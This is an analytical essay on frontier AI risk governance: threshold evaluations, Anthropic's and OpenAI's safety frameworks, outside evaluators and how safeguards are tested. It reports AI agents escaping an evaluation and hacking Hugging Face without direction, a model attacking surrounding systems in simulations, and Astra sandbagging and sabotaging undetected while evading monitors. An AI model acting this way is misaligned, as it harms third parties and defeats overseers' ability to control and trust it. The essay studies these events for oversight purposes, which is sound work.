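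### A trial with too few successes

In biology, a model's test results can differ greatly from how much it helps in practice. Models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but a novice doing laboratory work also needs steady hands and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether models help novices in a real laboratory.

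Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete harmless tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of participants with models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

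These percentages stand for four people and five people. The data are compatible with the models dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

This test catches 36% of dangerous models, if "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds. With the earlier example's 20% starting chance of danger and 10% false alarm rate, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 15%.

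Other results from the trial are weak evidence that models helped. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

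People can cite the trial's main outcome to argue for releasing a model, or the results on intermediate steps to argue for restricting it. Neither shows whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, because the thresholds don't quantify how much help is too much. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. Many participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and better models have since appeared. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

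### What a regulator or court would need

A company ordered to withhold a model will probably challenge the evidence, and a judge will want to know whether the tests would have produced different results if someone else had run them. A regulator can't simply cite an accepted method, because the field has a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The evidence therefore has to be strong enough to withstand a challenge without that consensus.

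The testers should fix the protocol in advance, including the tasks, the effort they will put into elicitation, the scoring rules and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. This protects those interpreting the results from pressure to pick a convenient rule afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used models. They later loosened some success criteria, including the amount of virus required, but they recorded the changes and made the change to the virus amount before they knew who was in which group. A court can assess such changes only if they are recorded.

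METR applied its standard rule for scoring cheating to Sol but didn't trust the result. A protocol should therefore set out what happens when a result is unusable, as well as how to score the test. If an inconclusive result triggers the same safeguards as a positive one, the developer has a reason to make the test conclusive, whereas the developer gains from an inconclusive result if it triggers no safeguards.

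A second team should be able to test the same version of the model on the same tasks and get a similar answer. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. A legal threshold in hours would have to name the set of tasks as well as the number. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, call for locked versions and for testers to set limits on attempts beforehand. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an estimate of uncertainty, a judge can't tell whether a model that scores just under the threshold is really below it.

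Outside testers need enough access to find what an attacker would find, and enough independence to report it. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without guardrails and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. METR acknowledged, however, that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on such information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

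Later in 2026, Anthropic gave METR deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could help rivals go faster.

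The missing details could help determine whether the company had reached a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. McCandlish's concern about rivals is a reason to keep the details from the public, but a regulator bound to confidentiality could still read them.

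The testers should also record what they did not test. Hong and colleagues note that their participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. An AI developer would list the threats it didn't test, the elicitation methods it didn't try and the tasks on which it had no usable data. A regulator with that list could order the developer to run the missing tests by a set date, and require safeguards until the results came in.

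## Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

Even with a complete record of the tests, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing the results with the threshold's wording and deciding how much doubt to tolerate. At the leading companies, the executives who make this judgment are also responsible for the sales and research that a declaration could delay.

### Who decides, and who can object

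OpenAI said in 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether every determination is reviewed.

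The decision also depends on the people who prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

At Anthropic, the policy in force in May 2025 left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, requires approval from the board and the trust for the company's risk report, but only if the decision to go ahead depends partly on *marginal risk*, meaning the danger that Anthropic's model adds to the danger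 from rivals' models.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) analysis by Williams and Freund, Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. A company could pass that check and still have misjudged a model.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, to approve its response plans. The company said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

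None of these policies lets an outsider overrule the decision. The public mostly learns of it from the company's own documents, such as Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's announcements.

### Why a company might avoid declaring

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In a personal account published alongside it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old policy was making it harder to assess risk honestly. His argument has four premises:

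1. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down, perhaps for years.
2. Rivals would have carried on, so the public would have gained little.
3. The evidence will spend a long time in a "grey zone", where a company can't make a good case that risk is low and can't convince others that it is high. A pause during that time would not persuade governments to restrain everyone.
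4. People who expect a declaration to do great damage and little good come under pressure to avoid making it.

He concludes that a company should not commit itself in advance to pausing alone.

The burden in the first premise comes mainly from security. The upper thresholds covered models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require that Anthropic protect such models' weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development or doing something almost as drastic.

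He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. As the main advocate of the new policy, he has a reason to criticise the old one, but his account also reflects badly on his employer, which makes it more credible.

His main evidence for the grey zone is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. The company applied them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after further work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

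The grey zone makes the pressure worse, because a company that stays silent is unlikely to be caught out. Suppose that a declaration would cost a company 100 units in delays and lost sales. If the company said nothing and someone later proved that the model had crossed the threshold, it would lose 400 units in fines and reputation. There is a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold but, because proof is hard to find, only a 20% chance that anyone could prove it. The expected loss from staying silent is

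0.5 × 0.2 × 400 = 40 units,

which is much less than the cost of declaring. A company that cared only about its own losses would declare if doing so cost less than 40 units, if the penalty exceeded 1,000 units, or if the chance of proof rose above 50%. Version 3.0 lowers the cost by removing the pause. A law could raise the penalty, and inspectors could improve the chance of proof.

The ASL-3 decision also complicates Karnofsky's conclusion, because Anthropic made it in the grey zone while the old policy and its pause commitment were still in force. Karnofsky credits that policy with making the company's filters harder to defeat, because people in many departments had to cooperate on a goal that few of them would have put first. The ASL-3 safeguards were difficult but possible to build, whereas he saw no feasible way to meet the security standard for the upper thresholds. This suggests that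 a binding commitment can work in the grey zone when the required safeguards are feasible.

It is less clear whether a pause would do any good. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money, though he accepts that a pause could become worthwhile. Williams and Freund think a pause would have sent a credible signal and might have prompted collective action. No company has tried a long pause. OpenAI paused some training for a few weeks in 2026, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it described as unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom. These delays were too short to show how governments and rivals would respond to a pause lasting years.

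### What Anthropic's version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table shows the changes that matter most for declarations, as Williams and Freund describe them.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment, with an escape clause if rivals took fewer precautions | No commitment to pause |
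| Safeguards for future models | Specified for two levels beyond current models | Specified for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from states | A company commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which required a case that the company had reduced risks to acceptable levels | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
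| Current ASL-3 protections | In force | A commitment to keep them whatever rivals do |
| Reporting | System cards, which describe a model and its tests | System cards, plus a report on overall risk every three to six months that also covers internal models if they pose significant extra risk |
| Plans | Broad standards for higher levels, with little detail | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

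The new policy also dropped its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. The company gave no reason.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the update, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and honoured it, it would have fallen behind. If it had instead used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred a company that openly said it would not pause and published more about the risks.

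But that extra information comes from Anthropic, which sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the company has significantly redacted it and a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in strategically important fields. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level, without much burden. They also argue that if rivals are the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds them.

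Critics object that a company can't be bound by a promise it is free to rewrite. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but considers the change a broken promise because employees had dismissed people who predicted it.

Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was far from easy and took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. He agrees that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment, but wants people to judge revisions on their merits. A year of internal argument would stop a hasty executive from dropping a commitment overnight. However, nobody outside Anthropic could block the revision, and the company removed the pause commitment when its leaders thought they might reach the upper thresholds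 within two years, so the critics are right from the standpoint of an outsider who wanted assurance about those thresholds.

### Two companies and three models

OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026, with stronger evidence. In July, agents running on its models left an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to attack it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. One of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and going online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was.

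OpenAI's first announcement attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". That description could easily have suggested Astra, the company's next major release, but OpenAI has said that Astra played no part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, identifies the main source as IM1, an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. Agents running on Sol played a smaller part.

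Before OpenAI had published these details, outside experts argued that its models had reached Critical, the level that requires a halt in development. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the internal model appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this, although he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether the models were Critical and promised a technical report, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*

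OpenAI's announcements about Astra, on 7 August and 1 September, concern a different model, so they are not a late answer to the experts. In August OpenAI said it had rated Sol as High. In September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not designated IM1 Critical.

There is a good case that it should have. Johnson's doubt about severity applies to only one of the two ways to reach Critical. The other is carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, and it doesn't mention severity. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents chose their own target while trying to complete an assigned task, and that the attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws. Epoch AI added that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led it to expect such capabilities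 from frontier models.

OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, or that many agents sharing their discoveries achieved more than one model could alone. The framework describes what "the model" can do and doesn't explain how to count a group of copies. But OpenAI could not exempt IM1 because it never planned to release the model, since the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

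| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI's IM1 | OpenAI's Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic could no longer make a good case that risk was low | A real attack on another company | Benchmarks and expert-led tests |
| Declaration | Applied ASL-3 as a precaution | No Critical designation by 1 September 2026 | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August; Critical on 1 September |
| Response | Filters, access controls and stronger security | OpenAI quarantined the weights and delayed some training | Stronger safeguards, then release on 3 September with limits on cyber use |

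OpenAI responded seriously to the attack even though it did not declare IM1 Critical. But without a declaration, outsiders can't tell whether the company was meeting the framework's requirements or setting its own. Anthropic's declaration led to a public report that outsiders can check, in which the company explained why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that staff who later wanted to change the filters knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

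Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI with Astra each had safeguards they considered good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the company had declared it Critical. New monitoring that OpenAI introduced that August adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but neither declaration led to a long halt. This fits Karnofsky's claim that companies find it easier to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are manageable, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

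### Reversing the burden of proof

A regulator could require the developer to show that risk is low, so that any remaining doubt leads to safeguards. Karnofsky says he would recommend a system inspired by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, if there were enough political support. Under such a system, developers could choose how to argue that their models were safe, but they would have to cover certain topics.

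This would change the earlier calculation. An inspector would only have to show that the company lacked a good case for low risk, which should be much easier in the grey zone than proving that the model had crossed the threshold. If the inspector had an 80% chance of showing this, the company's expected loss from staying silent would rise from 40 units to 320.

The main objection is that the grey zone could last for years, and a rule that stopped development until the company proved safety could halt it for just as long, even though the model might turn out to be harmless. Staff who thought the rule unreasonable might also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, a danger Karnofsky sees in any rigid requirement. The objection is strong if the company must stop development whenever its safety case falls short, but much weaker if the company only has to add filters and access controls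 it already knows how to build, as Anthropic did in 2025.

If the burden of proof is reversed, someone must also judge the developer's case. OpenAI's late-2026 proposal for shared thresholds puts this burden on developers, but InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors could judge the case without depending on the model's success. Karnofsky supports outside review but explains why Anthropic hesitated to commit to it at lower capability levels. An auditor would see sensitive information and have the credibility to criticise the company in public. Anthropic could not easily answer unreasonable criticism without revealing secrets. Independent auditors are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major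 donors to them.

These difficulties are real, but a company can also use them as an excuse to postpone scrutiny. Williams and Freund suggest that a firm commitment to hire auditors would encourage suitable organisations to develop.

By October 2026 Anthropic had gone further than its policy required. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that METR staff would receive access similar to that of employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The aim was to bring evaluators' knowledge of a company's systems closer to the company's own. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

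Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries Reuters reporting. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. The article also says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

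OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but their assignments are narrower. A six-person team from Apollo has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in one large training run.

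In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so none is designed to catch a failure to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. Calvin considered the projects reasonable but thought METR's assignment was extremely narrow.

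UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice, and argues that six people would struggle just to read the internal documents. More evaluators would help, but bank examiners also work for a public authority, while Anthropic chose METR and can require redactions. If METR thinks a model has crossed a threshold, it cannot declare so and can only publish its disagreement and hope that Anthropic responds.

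### Declaration by a public body

A public body could declare that a threshold has been crossed, which would separate the decision from the company's finances. It could also hold the company's rivals in its jurisdiction to the same decision, which would weaken Karnofsky's second premise.

Karnofsky doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on a particular company's risk practices. An agency would also know less than the developer and probably move more slowly. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and told the public the next day. An outside agency would first have to obtain and understand the results. If it lacked specialists, it might delegate the judgement to company staff, as aviation regulators do with parts of aircraft certification. Its officials might also restrict models too readily for fear of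 blame after an attack, or too rarely if their government wanted to win a technological race.

A more limited power would avoid some of these problems. The agency could ask a company whether a particular model had crossed a threshold and require a reasoned answer within, say, ten days. If the company missed the deadline or couldn't support its answer, the agency could impose the threshold's safeguards until the company provided a supported answer. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to answer Calvin's question about the model that attacked Hugging Face. The agency would not need to run every test itself, but it would need access to the company's evidence and the power to punish false answers.

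## Which safeguards must follow, and how they are shown to work

An agency that imposes the safeguards tied to a capability threshold has to know what they are and whether they work. The possible responses range from filtering one kind of question to halting training, and each leaves some way for harm to occur.

### What each response can do

| Response | Risk it lowers | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
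| Usage filters and monitoring | Users getting dangerous help through the developer's own service | Protect a model whose weights someone has stolen or published |
| Restricted access | Misuse by people the developer has no reason to trust | Stop a trusted user who turns malicious |
| Protection of weights | Theft by outsiders or staff | Stop misuse through the ordinary service |
| Measures against misaligned behaviour inside the company | Harmful actions that a model takes on its own, including before release | Guarantee that monitors will notice a model that hides what it is doing |
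| Delayed release | Public misuse while safeguards are unfinished | Prevent theft, or accidents during internal use |
| Halt in training | Further growth in dangerous abilities, and accidents during training | Remove abilities from existing models, or stop rivals |

Filters usually rely on *classifiers*, AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. These filters back up refusal training, which teaches the main model to turn down dangerous requests. If someone asks a model to coach them through making a weapon, the model should refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier should block the answer, and if that fails too, the company should detect the misuse through monitoring and close the account.

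Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains that filtering out data about pathogens also removes information that helps a model assist with vaccines, and that the model may still infer dangerous facts from harmless material. Methods that remove knowledge after training may be reversible with modest effort. Developers therefore rely more heavily on safeguards around the model.

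Delaying release does little to reduce the danger from a model that acts on its own, because such a model can cause harm from inside the developer's research systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Halting training reduces that danger more, but the company must still guard the weights it already has and control how its staff use them.

### Requiring a measure or an outcome

A rule can require a specific measure, such as installing classifiers, or an outcome, such as keeping residual risk below a set level. An inspector can easily check whether a classifier is running. But a developer could install one that misses most dangerous requests, or run a good one on only some of its systems.

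The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents and frontier training runs, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI could have satisfied a rule that required monitoring without specifying which runs to cover.

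An outcome is closer to what the public cares about, and it lets the developer find the cheapest way to get there. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate the risk. Suppose a rule caps the expected number of successful attacks at 0.01 a year. A company estimates that 100 people a year will seek help with a weapon, that its filters will stop 95% of them and that 1% of the rest will succeed. The expected number of attacks is

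100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05,

or five times the cap. The company could comply by improving its filters until they stop 99% of these people. It could also comply by deciding that only 20 people will try, which costs nothing and leaves the model exactly as dangerous as before.

Vague wording gives developers a similar way to avoid strict safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that this phrase would fit any level of dangerous capability, so it doesn't explain what the High standard requires. The framework lists possible safeguards and tests for High models, but OpenAI calls them illustrative and doesn't say what results would count as passing. The framework has no such list for Critical models.

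The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but a careless competitor can still influence how much protection OpenAI requires.

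A rule could combine the two approaches by naming the safeguard, the systems it must cover, the test it must pass and the score that counts as passing. For example, it might require every use of the model, including internal use, to go through filters that an outside red team cannot defeat in 500 hours. OpenAI's process has many of these parts. For each risk, its staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a minimum level of performance. If a regulator could see those minimums, it could check whether the safeguards met them.

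### What ASL-3 changed at Anthropic

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the filters that Anthropic built to meet its ASL-3 standard a partial success. He believes the policy made them more resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Researchers prioritized Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Staff across the company then had to build the classifiers into products, keep them fast and cheap, and respond to customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. They also had to decide which customers to exempt and get other platforms that offered Anthropic's models to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The gains were limited to the uses the classifiers targeted.

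The effects on security were mixed. Anthropic built up its security staff and concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy the weights out. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

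Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available, and the new limits on data, the company's most prominent security measure, were not enough to achieve it. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, in which case he believes Anthropic probably met it even without those limits.

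Karnofsky is an insider who advised on the work, and he gives no measurements of how well the classifiers or the security perform. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. His criticism of the security work is easier to believe than his praise for the classifiers, because he accepts some of the blame for emphasising protecting model weights.

### How testers check a safeguard

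OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or find that the safeguards are inadequate.

The framework suggests measuring how much time and money a red team needs to get forbidden help, how many accounts it can open undetected, and how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak. To test safeguards against misaligned behaviour, a red team can train a model to misbehave and check whether the monitors catch it. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards separately and together, because separate tests locate a weak component and combined tests can reveal failures that don't appear when each component is tested alone.

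A model that refuses most harmful requests can still fail against someone who keeps trying. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Much therefore depends on whether classifiers block the answer when the model doesn't refuse, and whether monitoring leads the company to close the account before the twentieth attempt.

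A model may also look safe after mitigation either because it knows little or because it refuses to share what it knows. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test for both. To illustrate, they tested four models released in 2024, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate dangerous knowledge. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and had a second AI system judge whether each model complied.

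| Model | Correct chemistry answers | Dangerous requests fulfilled | Implication, using cut-offs of 60% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Release only through a controlled service and protect the weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Wider access may be safe |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Wider access may be safe |

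A test of chemistry knowledge alone would have put GPT-4o and o1 in the same group, while a test of refusals alone would have put o1 with the two less knowledgeable models. If the cut-off for knowledge were 80%, all four might be suitable for release, but GPT-4o's result would still be a reason for OpenAI to improve its safeguards before building a more capable model.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) is a demonstration rather than a safety assessment, and it calls its own cut-offs arbitrary. The researchers could not access versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the public versions to answer. For the three models that mostly refused, 10 to 15 per cent of 39 requests is only four to six, too few to rank them. The requests were also direct, so the results don't show how the models would respond to someone determined to get past their refusals.

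The team's work on Meta's Llama 3 models supports the case for testing before mitigation. When the researchers trained these models to stop refusing, the models kept their scores on the chemistry questions, so the refusals had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the practice of repeating capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, calling it "flawed". A low score on such a test might mean only that the model refuses those particular questions. Refusals can also hide what a model is capable of, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts them as successes when assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology.

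Safeguards against misaligned behaviour are harder to verify. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built simulations to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, provided Astra did not recognise that it was being tested.

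Monitoring is meant to catch what such tests miss, and it may work less well on Astra than on Sol. In its safety overview for the release, OpenAI reported that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that asked for evasion. Even so, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is better at avoiding them.

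### Rating a safeguard failure

No safeguard stops every attempt, so companies need to decide which failures to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft scale scores each of four components from 0 to 3.

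| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar abilities to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

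The first two components measure severity and the others measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use therefore doesn't rate highly if attackers can get what it offers elsewhere. A company should still address a problem that scores zero, but under its ordinary policies and security ratings.

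The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. A draft that Anthropic published in July with industry partners uses a similar moving baseline. SecurityBrief UK illustrates this with Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before it was publicly disclosed would have given attackers a major advantage. The same help would now count as no gain because existing scanners and models can find the flaw.

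A moving baseline suits a team deciding which jailbreak to fix today. But a rule that sets a deadline for fixing critical failures needs a fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's thresholds. Otherwise a failure rated critical this year could be rated low next year. The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

### What followed OpenAI's Critical designation

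Read alone, the framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model would let OpenAI resume work once it had "specified" adequate safeguards, even if it had not built them. Another passage also requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

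OpenAI began pausing work before it declared Astra Critical. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then restored them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a pause covering only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

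The formal designation on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted that run, did not lead to another halt. A strict reader could argue that the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered all Astra development. OpenAI could answer that Astra was not yet officially Critical, or that the new controls already met the required standard. Outsiders can't settle the argument from the framework's text because it doesn't describe a Critical standard.

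When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. This burden on defenders and ordinary users is hard to avoid, because the same knowledge can help someone protect a system or attack it.

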